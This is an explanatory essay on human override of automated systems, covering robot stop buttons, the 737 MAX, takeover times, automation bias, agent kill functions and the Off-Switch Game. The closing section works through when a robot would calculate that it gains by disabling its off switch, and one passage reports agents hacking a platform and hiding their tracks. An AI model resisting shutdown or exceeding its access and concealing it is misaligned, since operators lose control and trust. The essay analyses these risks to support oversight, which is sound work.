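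The checks can also vary with the command. A red button on the robot needs no login, because the person pressing it has to be standing there and can do little harm by stopping one machine. A remote command that stops every robot in the building needs a stricter check, because an intruder could use it to shut down the warehouse or leave robots blocking its exits. Steering needs the strictest check. The Machinery Regulation allows either a mode selector that locks in each position, such as a key switch on the robot, or another method that restricts certain functions to certain categories of operator, such as a personal login.

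VDA's specification explicitly excludes cybersecurity and leaves it to whoever configures the message server. That is a legitimate choice for a document about message formats, but a warehouse firm could comply fully and still have vehicles that accept driving commands from an unauthorized person on its network.

### Why the path should not run through the software it overrides

If the navigation software also processes the stop command, a freeze that keeps the machine from avoiding a person in the aisle will also keep it from responding to the stop button. ISO/IEC's separation between the system that implements the AI and the system that controls it suggests a remedy, but systems shown as separate on a diagram can still depend on the same component.

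Suppose the navigation software makes a dangerous error on one trip in 1,000, and the override fails on one attempt in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both happen on about one trip in a million. If a tenth of the software's errors have a cause that also disables the override, that rises to about one trip in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Making the override button more reliable would hardly change that figure, because nearly all of the risk comes from the shared cause.

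McDermid says an operator should have an independent source of knowledge, which a shared sensor takes away. If she watches through the camera the software uses for navigation, a smear on the lens can hide a person from both her and the software. A second camera on the ceiling or a worker in the aisle with a radio would help.

An override command sent over a shared network may not reach the robot if part of that network fails. In the design by Wagner and colleagues, the fleet management system relays manual driving commands to the robot 20 times a second. This suits their main purpose, which is to free robots that have got stuck, but a failure of that system would also disable the manual controls. Under VDA's specification, a robot that loses its connection continues to the last point the central software has cleared. If that point is 20 metres ahead, a robot at full speed drives on for ten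 seconds while the operator can't reach it over that connection. The specification states that it is not a safety standard, so protection has to come from elsewhere, such as the robot's own obstacle detection and a stop button on its body.

Loss of power is a simpler problem. A brake that needs electricity to hold the wheels fails when the battery does, but a brake can instead be designed to need electricity to stay open, so that it closes by itself when the power fails. The Machinery Regulation requires that a failure of the power supply or network neither create a hazard nor prevent the machine from stopping.

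### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two air crashes show what can happen when a person's command prevails only for a moment. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and on both flights software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS followed fixed rules written by engineers and used no machine learning, but the question of whose command prevails arises in the same way for an AI system.

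The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, describes how MCAS worked. The MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and sat higher and farther forward, which in some manoeuvres made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow. MCAS compensated by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large. It relied on a single sensor for that angle, and the reading was wrong on both flights. MCAS operated only when the autopilot was off, so software could still move the stabiliser while pilots were flying by hand. The Los Angeles Times' account of the Indonesian investigation, *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), adds that the Lion Air crew didn't know the system existed.

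The pilots had three ways to resist it, each with a serious limitation:

- **Electric trim switches on the control wheel.** These moved the stabiliser back and overrode MCAS while a pilot pressed them. Releasing them reset MCAS, and if the sensor still showed a high angle, it pushed the nose down again five seconds later.
- **The control column.** On other 737s, pulling the column back also interrupts any automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser. MCAS had to move the stabiliser nose-down precisely while a pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled that interruption whenever MCAS was active. The column still moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the stabiliser, but repeated MCAS commands could exceed what the elevators could counteract.
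- **The cutout switches.** These cut power to the motor that moved the stabiliser and stopped MCAS for good. They also disabled the pilots' own electric trim and left them with a hand-turned wheel. Satcom Guru (2019), a specialist aviation blog, explains that the wheel becomes very hard to turn when the stabiliser is far out of position and the pilots are still pulling on the column, as they may have to do to keep the nose up.

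The commands added up because MCAS moved the stabiliser by a set amount, regardless of where it already was. One activation could move it by as much as 2.5 degrees. If a pilot corrected only 1.5 degrees each time, three full activations would leave it 3 degrees out of position. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, MCAS activated four times on the Ethiopian flight, and the crew eventually could not oppose it with either the column or the electric trim.

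The override worked on the flight immediately before the Lion Air crash, when the same aircraft had the same fault and the crew used the cutout switches and landed safely at their destination. The FAA concluded that an average crew could deal with the failure, and in November 2018 it ordered airlines to use a revised procedure. The Ethiopian crash happened four months later. MCAS was not the only cause of the Lion Air crash. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes an Indonesian investigator as saying that nine factors had to coincide.

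Boeing's tests had missed the problem. According to the Los Angeles Times, the company's simulator trials never covered repeated activation, and it had assumed that crews would respond correctly within three seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), an international review of the certification, found that nobody had designed human-factors tests for MCAS. It also found a gap in the rules, which focused certification of a modified aircraft on the changes and whatever they affected. The angle sensors affected MCAS but were neither new nor affected by it, so the review recommended that certification also cover existing parts that influence a change. The same gap could open when a manufacturer updates a robot's navigation software and leaves an old sensor in place.

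The redesigned MCAS compares two angle-of-attack sensors and doesn't act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pressing the trim switches no longer resets it. If a pilot interrupts it, it can finish the original movement afterwards but can't start another. A separate limit preserves enough elevator movement for pilots to control the aircraft. Boeing's *737 max software updates* states that pilots can always override MCAS by pulling back on the column. The two flight control computers now check each other's stabiliser commands and stop erroneous ones. Boeing also separated wires that had run too close together.

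Most of these changes restrict what the software can do and leave the pilots' controls largely unchanged. The FAA had required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

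## Whether a person can notice, decide and act in time

Every override depends on how quickly a person can act. Boeing, for example, assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. The time budget for an override is the time between the first sign of a hazard and the last moment at which an intervention can still prevent harm. In that time, the person must detect the hazard, understand it, decide what to do and act, and the system must then respond. If these steps together take longer than the time budget, the override fails even when the button, the link and the brakes all work.

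### Calculating the time budget

Suppose a person is standing 10 metres ahead of the warehouse robot, which brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice the braking rate. At 2 metres per second, it needs 1 metre to stop, so it can travel 9 metres, which takes 4.5 seconds, before the brakes must start to work. At 3 metres per second, it needs 2.25 metres to stop, which reduces that time to about 2.6 seconds.

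The time available before the robot must start braking is d/v − v/2a, where d is the distance, v the speed and a the braking rate. Higher speed shortens this time because the robot covers the distance sooner and needs more room to stop.

| Speed (metres per second) | Stopping distance (metres) | Time budget (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 9.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 |

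The operator has only part of this time. Suppose the camera picture reaches her 0.3 seconds late and the stop command takes 0.5 seconds to travel back. She notices the shape after 1.5 seconds, then needs another second to see that it is a person and not a stack of boxes, half a second to decide and 0.4 seconds to press the button. The total is 4.2 seconds, and at 2 metres per second the robot stops with 60 centimetres to spare. At 3 metres per second it would reach the person after 3.3 seconds, before it had begun to brake. The figures for the operator are made up, but a manufacturer could measure each of them.

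If the person is also walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the time available at the lower speed falls from 4.5 seconds to about 2.7.

If measurements showed that operators needed 7 seconds, the designer could give them a clear view of 15 metres or limit the robot to about 1.35 metres per second. Better brakes would hardly help, because even a robot that stopped instantly would leave operators only 5 seconds at 2 metres per second. The draft European standard's clause on the reaction timeframe could usefully require a calculation like this for each hazard.

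Sometimes no operator could realistically notice, decide and act in the time available. For those cases McDermid, in his post for the University of York, describes an "automated off switch", such as the one stock markets use to suspend trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. Someone has to check beforehand that the switch will detect trouble and act fast enough.

### How long drivers take to regain control

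Most measurements of human takeover come from research on cars that drive themselves until they meet a situation they can't handle and then ask the driver to take over. Takeover time runs from that request, or from the event itself, until the driver intervenes. Many researchers count the driver as having intervened once they have turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way down.

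*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

Much of that range comes from the task rather than the people. The slowest average was in an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues describe shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Drivers took 1.14 seconds on average when they had 3 seconds, and 3.04 when they had 7. People use spare time to check their mirrors and adjust their seat, so a long takeover time doesn't prove that a driver couldn't have been faster.

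*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, a report on tests of two production-style systems in real cars, describes 2.72 seconds as roughly the minimum a driver needs to regain control safely. The figure comes from Zhang and colleagues, who warn against using their results to set a safe time budget. It is an average of averages, nearly all from simulators, and it usually leaves out drivers who never responded. Collisions depend on the slowest responses, such as that of a driver who has fallen asleep.

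*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, notes that a minority of drivers take far longer than average to respond, so a time limit based on the mean leaves them without time to avoid a crash. In one experiment it lists, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If those times follow a log-normal distribution, as reaction times commonly do, a limit equal to the mean would be too short for about four in ten of these drivers. The limit would have to be 7.8 seconds to cover 95% of them, and a little over 10 seconds to cover 99%. A standard should therefore specify the share of people who must succeed, and count anyone who never responds as a failure.

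A standard also has to define a successful takeover, because drivers regain the controls sooner than they understand the road around them. In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator set up as a German motorway. Some drove by hand, some watched the automation, and others read or played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove at 120 kilometres per hour. After heavy distraction, 90 per cent of drivers had looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands and feet in place within 6 to 7, and had switched off the automation within 7 to 8, but they needed 12 to 15 seconds to glance at a mirror and the speedometer. Between the eighth second and the twelfth, a car at that speed travels more than 130 metres while its driver is in control but may not know what is beside the car.

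Simulators may exaggerate or understate these times, since nobody in them can get hurt. In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues (2023) gave 30 drivers four requests each to take over on public roads, after five or six minutes of automated driving. All of them switched off the automation within 10 seconds. In 72 per cent of cases, they first looked at the instrument display, then moved their hands and feet.

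*The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) reports that a notable number of drivers on a test track hit an obstacle while supervising a highly reliable assistance system that gave no warning. When an automated system issued a takeover request before the same event, nobody crashed. Pipkorn could not confirm the severe effects found in simulator studies, although drivers on public roads looked at the road ahead less than in manual driving for up to 15 seconds after a request. All the participants were Volvo Cars employees, so the general public might do worse.

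The unwarned drivers are the better comparison for a warehouse operator who has to spot the danger herself. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports experiments in which a car steered itself behind another vehicle for half an hour, until that vehicle changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed while looking at the object. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some had been told about the system's limits, but they apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle. An eye-tracking camera would have recorded them as attentive, although they had completed only the detection step of the time budget and not the understanding step.

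Real products can leave even less time than the experiments do. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars issued takeover requests only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before they left their lane, so a driver who waited for the request had almost no chance of taking over in time.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) reports that researchers often use a fixed budget of 7 seconds for the driver to take control. It proposes predicting how long the driver will need and adding a buffer. Liang and colleagues favour the same approach because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. But the prediction can be wrong, and a driver whom the software wrongly classes as alert gets too little time. A standard could allow adaptive budgets above a fixed minimum.

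### Following a system that is wrong

Even with enough time, a person may fail to override a system when they should. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors that automation bias produces. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. An override can prevent either error only if the person doubts the system in time.

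Experience only partly protects people against wrong AI advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI rating that was deliberately wrong for 12 of the 40. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating in 79.7 per cent of cases when the AI was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent, so they still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

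*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) gives a more favourable and more detailed picture. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then could change their answers after seeing a language model's answer with its cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Across 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

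The cases where physician and model disagreed matter most for overrides. In 48 decisions the physician was right and the model wrong, and the physician kept the correct answer in 31 of them, or 65 per cent. Physicians who saw no cited source supporting the model's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, but those who thought a source supported it did so in only 8 of 23. The groups are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so those already inclined to switch may have judged them more generously. Even so, a citation that looks relevant is a poor safeguard if it makes a wrong answer harder to reject.

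Reported rates of automation bias can look contradictory because they are calculated from different totals. *Chanda and colleagues*' physicians gave up a correct answer for the model's wrong one in 17 decisions, which is 2 per cent of all decisions but 35 per cent of those in which the model could have misled them. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial in which pathologists worked with and without AI, reports that accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6 per cent of observations. That is reassuring about the combined result with that model, but it reveals little about how well the pathologists would cope with a model that was wrong more often. A standard that limits automation bias would have to set the limit as a percentage of the decisions in which the model could have misled the person.

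Effort and attitude also affect whether people correct an AI system's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. An interface that lets people accept an output with one click but requires a written justification for changing it therefore makes them more likely to accept errors, although the justification may be useful for later review.

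### When overrides add errors

A person can also override a system that was right. Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. An operator reviews them all, corrects 30 of the errors and wrongly overrides 38 correct outputs. With the 20 errors she missed and the 38 she introduced, there are now 58 errors, 8 more than without her review.

The operator catches 60 per cent of the errors and wrongly overrides only 4 per cent of the 950 correct outputs, but correct outputs are so much more common that her wrongful overrides outnumber the errors she catches. To break even, she would have to keep wrongful overrides to about 3 per cent of correct outputs. A useful operator has to be more selective as the system improves. If it made only 10 errors in 1,000 cases, she would catch 6 at the same rate, and more than 6 wrongful overrides among the 990 correct outputs would outweigh the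 benefit.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a pathology experiment in which experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw AI advice. In 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25 per cent threshold 67 times, which corrected 29 errors and replaced 38 correct judgements with wrong ones. These experts changed their answers to match the machine, whereas an operator who overrides an AI changes its output to match her own view, but in both cases the benefit depends on how often the change is right.

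*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were more promising in creating content and where people alone outperformed the AI. The comparison is demanding, since a hospital, for example, doesn't know in advance whether the doctor or the software will do better on its patients. The finding still undermines the assumption that adding a person must make a good system safer.

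Trials with doctors show a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial on managing patients, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not necessarily do better than the model alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first or the second opinion, but doctors using it had no clear advantage over the AI alone.

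Field evidence is scarcer and harder to interpret, because hospitals and courts rarely assign overrides at random. A population-scale mammography study cited in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* found that accuracy was 0.871 with computer-aided detection and 0.919 without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That software was much weaker than current models, but the result shows that a tool meant to catch missed cancers can make screening less accurate overall in everyday use.

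*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reply to Vaccaro and colleagues, argues that research has paid too little attention to whether people can learn when to trust the AI, for instance through feedback on their decisions. Statistically combining independent human and AI judgements reliably beats using either alone. So people often have useful information that the AI lacks, and an override is one rather crude way to use it.

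Counting errors also assumes that they are equally bad. Suppose each missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrongful override. Without the operator, the 50 errors cause 500 units of harm. With her, the 20 missed errors cause 200 units and the 38 wrongful overrides add 38, for a total of 238. The operator helps less where a wrongful override can do as much harm as a missed error, as with a diagnosis or a prison sentence. Giving someone the power to replace those decisions therefore requires evidence that the replacements are good.

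### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can do so. He argues that the evidence, including evidence on judges and police officers who work with algorithms, suggests they cannot.

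His second point is that requiring oversight that doesn't work wastes effort and makes a faulty system look acceptable. An agency or vendor can answer criticism of a risk score by saying that a judge makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person who failed to override. Similarly, a warehouse firm that runs its robots at 3 metres per second can cite the operator's stop button as a safeguard, even though she had 2.6 seconds and needed more than 4.

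Green instead wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

There are good replies to the first part of Green's argument. The dermatologists corrected nearly five times as many answers as they spoiled, so people are not generally incapable of working with AI advice. Green was also writing about government decisions, in which an official has to judge whether an opaque score is right. Seeing that someone is standing in front of a robot is much easier, provided there is time. And if an algorithm stops an applicant's benefits because it has confused her with someone of the same name, she needs an official who can correct the mistake, which a review before adoption can't do.

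The argument about legitimacy is harder to answer. It applies whenever authorities accept an override without checking whether it succeeds, even if people don't always fail. Green's own proposal allows overrides that pass such a check. A standard could adopt that part of the proposal by counting an override as a safeguard only after the provider has shown, with representative operators and realistic errors, that it reduces harm.

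### Alerts, workload and practice

An alert can shorten detection, the first stage of the time budget. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, a takeover request cut the average response time by 0.58 seconds compared with no request. People responded 1.41 seconds faster to requests by sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, though that figure comes from only a few studies. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates alerts with takeover times about 65 per cent shorter. It also links quicker takeovers with harsher braking and steering and moderately more crashes, so a designer shouldn't treat speed as the only goal. The two analyses differ on whether urgency and heavy traffic speed people up or slow them down, which is a good reason to test the actual product.

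False alerts wear people out. If the robots make 10,000 trips and somebody is in the way on 10 of them, an alarm that catches all 10 but also sounds on 1 per cent of the other trips will produce about 100 false alerts. About ten in every eleven alerts will then be false. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an aid. A more sensitive alarm could therefore slow the response to a real emergency.

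The time budget limits how much one operator can oversee. An operator who checks six robots in turn, for 2 seconds each, may leave a given robot unchecked for 10 seconds, while the time budget for each is 4.5 seconds. Without a reliable alert, she can't protect people from all six, however conscientious she is. In slower work, too many cases cause the same problem, but less visibly. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that people who review decisions to ban Gmail accounts have many cases and a tight schedule. In the pathology experiment, time pressure left the rate of automation bias at about 7 per cent but made the resulting errors larger.

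Practice shortens response times. Drivers in Zhang and colleagues' analysis took control about a second faster the second time than the first. Some of that gain may have come from expecting another request, and it could fade over months of uneventful driving. McDermid warns that skills decline when people rarely use them, which is a particular problem here because people seldom need to override a good system. Regular drills are the obvious remedy. Drivers also took 1.33 seconds longer to take control when they were holding a device, so requiring operators to keep their hands free may help more than a better warning sound.

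General instruction about AI does not fully protect people from its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received error-free advice. The trial doesn't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

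People can also be asked to form their own view before they see the AI's suggestion. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion first. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to commit to an answer first reduces over-reliance. Explanations help mainly when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem from scratch, and can otherwise increase over-reliance. A radiologist can take some extra time to read a scan before she opens the AI's report, but the warehouse operator has only 4.5 seconds, which is too short for a comparable step.

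Warnings tied to the individual case look promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one with 72 AI-trained physicians. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained serious errors. One group also saw a reminder of how accurate the model had been on a benchmark, and a traffic light with a numerical rating for each recommendation. The researchers obtained the rating by averaging the assessments of three different language models. Physicians who saw both the reminder and the traffic light scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, if all three models share ChatGPT's mistake, the light will be green for a wrong recommendation.

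## Stopping and shutting down

Stopping is the simplest override because the operator doesn't have to decide what the system should do instead. The warehouse operator who sees a shape in the aisle can stop the robot before she knows whether it is a person or a stack of boxes. Not waiting to find out cuts her total response time from 4.2 seconds to 3.2. She will sometimes stop the robot for a stack of boxes, which causes a short delay.

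Engineers developed the detailed stopping rules in machine safety for equipment whose dangerous parts are all in one place. These rules suit robots well but need some adaptation for AI software that can start work on other computers.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. They differ in what happens to the power supply of the actuators, the parts that produce movement. The American standard NFPA 79 has the same three, as Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* explains.

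A category 0 stop removes the power immediately. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, describes this as an uncontrolled stop. If the robot has no brakes that work without power, it rolls until friction stops it, which takes 5 metres if it is moving at 2 metres per second and friction slows it by 0.4 metres per second squared. A brake that closes when the power fails might stop it in half a metre, but hard enough to throw a crate off the top.

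In a category 1 stop, the machine keeps power while it brakes and loses it once it has stopped. The robot brakes at its usual rate, stops within 1 metre with its load in place, and then has no power to move again. This depends on the electronics that control the motors, and if they have frozen, the robot keeps going. A separate timer can cut the power after, say, 1.5 seconds, but at full speed the robot will have covered 3 metres by then.

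Category 2 is also a controlled stop, but it leaves the power on, so the robot can hold its position on a ramp while a forklift passes and set off again quickly. But a software error can also set it moving. Motor Control Warehouse's *E Stop safety measures* notes that category 2 is not usually considered suitable for emergency stops.

Control Design recommends category 1 for emergencies. That suits a robot carrying a tall load, but a low, empty robot with a good mechanical brake may be safer with category 0, which stops it sooner and depends on fewer components. A standard that required only "a stop function" would leave the choice to the manufacturer, even though stopping distances in these examples range from half a metre to 5 metres.

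### The emergency stop

ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, requires in its 2006 edition that a single human action trigger the stop. This would rule out a menu or a confirmation box.

If an operator must also click "Are you sure?", stopping the system takes two actions. ISO (2006) includes hazards from normal operation as well as from malfunctions and human error, so a child in the aisle justifies an emergency stop even if the robot has no fault. According to a summary by Eaton, a maker of electrical equipment, the EU's machinery directive requires at least one emergency stop on every machine.

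Mechanical latching, which keeps the button in once someone has pressed it, is one of two features that the 2006 edition made compulsory. ISO lists both in its foreword as significant changes. According to Motor Control Warehouse, the button must latch as soon as its electrical contact opens, however slowly a person presses it, and must not latch unless the contact has opened. Without the first rule, a half-pressed button could stop the robot and then let it restart when the worker's hand slipped. Without the second, a button could stay in and look pressed while the robot kept moving.

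The second feature is a manual reset. Somebody has to release the button by hand, so the stop can't expire after ten seconds or end because the software detects that the aisle is clear. Releasing the button doesn't restart the machine, which takes a separate step. ISO (1996) set out the sequence in the first edition: a person becomes aware of the need to stop, triggers the stop and later resets it, after which the machinery "can be restarted". Requiring a separate restart protects the person doing the reset, who is standing next to the robot and would be hit first if it drove off.

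Under these rules, stopping and restarting the warehouse robot takes three separate actions. A worker presses the red button on its body, someone checks the aisle and releases the button, and an authorised operator then gives a start command.

The remote operator's stop command is harder to fit into this scheme. An on-screen button can't latch mechanically, and its signal depends on the radio link. A physical button on her desk would solve the first problem but not the second. Her command is still useful, but it should count as an addition to the button on the robot. The robot should also store her stop command, so that restarting her computer doesn't cancel the stop.

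An emergency stop also doesn't necessarily end the danger. The ISO standard doesn't cover functions such as reversing a movement, although they may be part of an emergency stop. If the robot has pinned a worker against a shelf, stopping it leaves him pinned, so the designer has to provide a way to release the brakes or back the robot away.

### What a stop has to reach in software

A wheeled robot stops moving when its wheels stop. An AI agent, software that chooses its own series of actions and uses other programs to carry out a task, can leave work running in several places. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a campaign statement, calls for mechanisms that let operators of powerful AI systems "promptly shut them down". An engineer building such a mechanism needs to know what has to shut down.

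Suppose the warehouse firm uses an agent to reorder stock. The agent places orders through a purchasing system and uses five helper agents to compare prices, each of which has started four searches. A manager notices that the main agent is ordering ten times as many pallets as the firm needs and presses stop. If the command ends only the main agent, the other 25 processes (five helpers and 20 searches) keep running.

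| What may still be active | In the example | What the stop has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It is composing the next order | End the run, so that it produces no more output |
| Tools it is using | The purchasing system is processing an order | Withdraw the agent's access and cancel requests in progress |
| Tasks started elsewhere | Five helpers and their 20 searches | Reach every one and confirm that it has ended |
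| Copies | A second copy of the agent orders for another warehouse | Stop one copy or all of them, as the manager chooses |
| Actions already queued | A payment will go out at midnight | Remove it before it is due |

The order of these steps matters because the agent can refill the queue if the manager clears it first, and the helpers can keep placing orders if she ends the main agent first. It is usually better to withdraw access to the purchasing system and the bank first, which also blocks processes that nobody has found yet. She can then end the processes, clear the queue and check what is left.

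The three stop categories have rough equivalents here. Ending every process at once resembles category 0 and could leave an order in the system without a delivery address. In the equivalent of category 1, the agent has a few seconds to finish or undo its current step, then loses access whether or not it has finished. Pausing the agent with its access intact resembles category 2. This is fine while the manager checks a figure, but it is a poor emergency stop for the same reason as on the robot.

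Thousands of companies may use the same model, so a standard would have to specify who can stop which copies. The warehouse manager should be able to stop her own firm's agents without affecting those of other firms. The provider would normally decide whether to shut the model down everywhere. The standard would have to specify both functions, because a fault in one firm's setup calls for stopping only that firm's agents, while a fault in the model may require shutting down every copy.

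To stop many agents at once, an operator also needs a reliable list of them. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 and at times tried to cover their tracks. An operator who relied on such agents to report what they had started could easily miss something. The computers the agents run on should keep the list instead, just as the warehouse operator needs a view of the aisle that doesn't come from the robot's own software.

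### The kill function in algorithmic trading

Financial firms already have to build a stop of this kind. A trading algorithm's orders can remain at an exchange after the algorithm has stopped. Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires an investment firm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel "any or all" of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it is connected to. The requirement has applied since January 2018 (Better Regulation, *Article 12 Kill functionality*).

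The words "any or all" let the firm cancel only the orders of one faulty algorithm, or cancel everything if it doesn't know where the fault is. To make this possible, the article also requires the firm to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client responsible for each order. Client orders are covered too, so a firm can't leave them out because somebody else made the decision. The same rule would help the warehouse manager, who could stop one agent's work without halting all purchasing if every order and every helper carried the identity of the agent that started it.

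ESMA (2017), the EU's securities regulator, said that the article does not in practice require a firm to connect its systems so that a single button cancels everything. This spares firms an expensive rebuild and avoids relying on one component that could fail. But a trader who has to clear four systems needs longer than a trader with one, and may miss a system. The article requires immediate cancellation but sets no time limit in seconds, so the firm has to show that its own arrangement is fast enough.

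Trading venues also need a kill function. FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), the British financial regulator's copy of the companion rules, lists when to use it. A venue cancels a member's orders if the member asks because it can't cancel them itself for technical reasons, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the market operator or an authority has ordered a suspension. The first case gives the member a way to cancel orders without relying on its own broken system. A warehouse firm could similarly arrange for its bank to hold payments on request, even if the firm's own computers had frozen.

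The precedent has limits. If an algorithm has sent 1,000 orders and the exchange has executed 400 of them, the kill function can cancel the other 600, but the firm still owns whatever the 400 bought. Undoing completed trades is a separate power, which the companion rules give to the venue for certain malfunctions of its own systems. Article 12 covers orders, not the program that creates them, so unless the firm also stops the algorithm, it may soon face new orders. Cancelling can also cause a loss. If the algorithm has bought shares on one exchange and has an order to sell them on another, cancelling the sell order leaves the firm holding shares it never meant to keep.

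### Why a system might avoid being stopped

A conventional trading algorithm does not interfere with its kill function, because nobody has programmed it to. A system that works out for itself how to reach a goal might interfere, since being stopped would usually prevent it from reaching that goal. It could do this without any fear of death. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes co-author Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

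"The Off-Switch Game" models shutdown as a game between a human and a robot. The robot wants what is best for the human but isn't sure what that is. It moves first and can act without asking (for example, by disabling its off switch), propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Being off is worth 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. A human who always judges correctly would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The robot does better by leaving the off switch alone, because the human can tell whether the action is good and the robot can't.

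Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. The good action goes ahead less often, which reduces its contribution to 7 − 7p, and the bad one sometimes goes ahead, which subtracts 3p. Waiting is then worth 7 − 10p, which exceeds 4 only if p is below 0.3. A robot that expected its operator to be wrong more often than that would calculate that it did better by disabling the switch.

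The threshold of 0.3 equals the probability that the action is bad. When gains and losses are equal and the action is more likely good than bad, the robot benefits from waiting only if the human's error rate is lower than the robot's estimate of the probability that the action is bad. A robot that was 95 per cent sure of its action would defer only to someone with an error rate below 5 per cent. A robot that was completely certain would neither gain nor lose by waiting for a perfect human.

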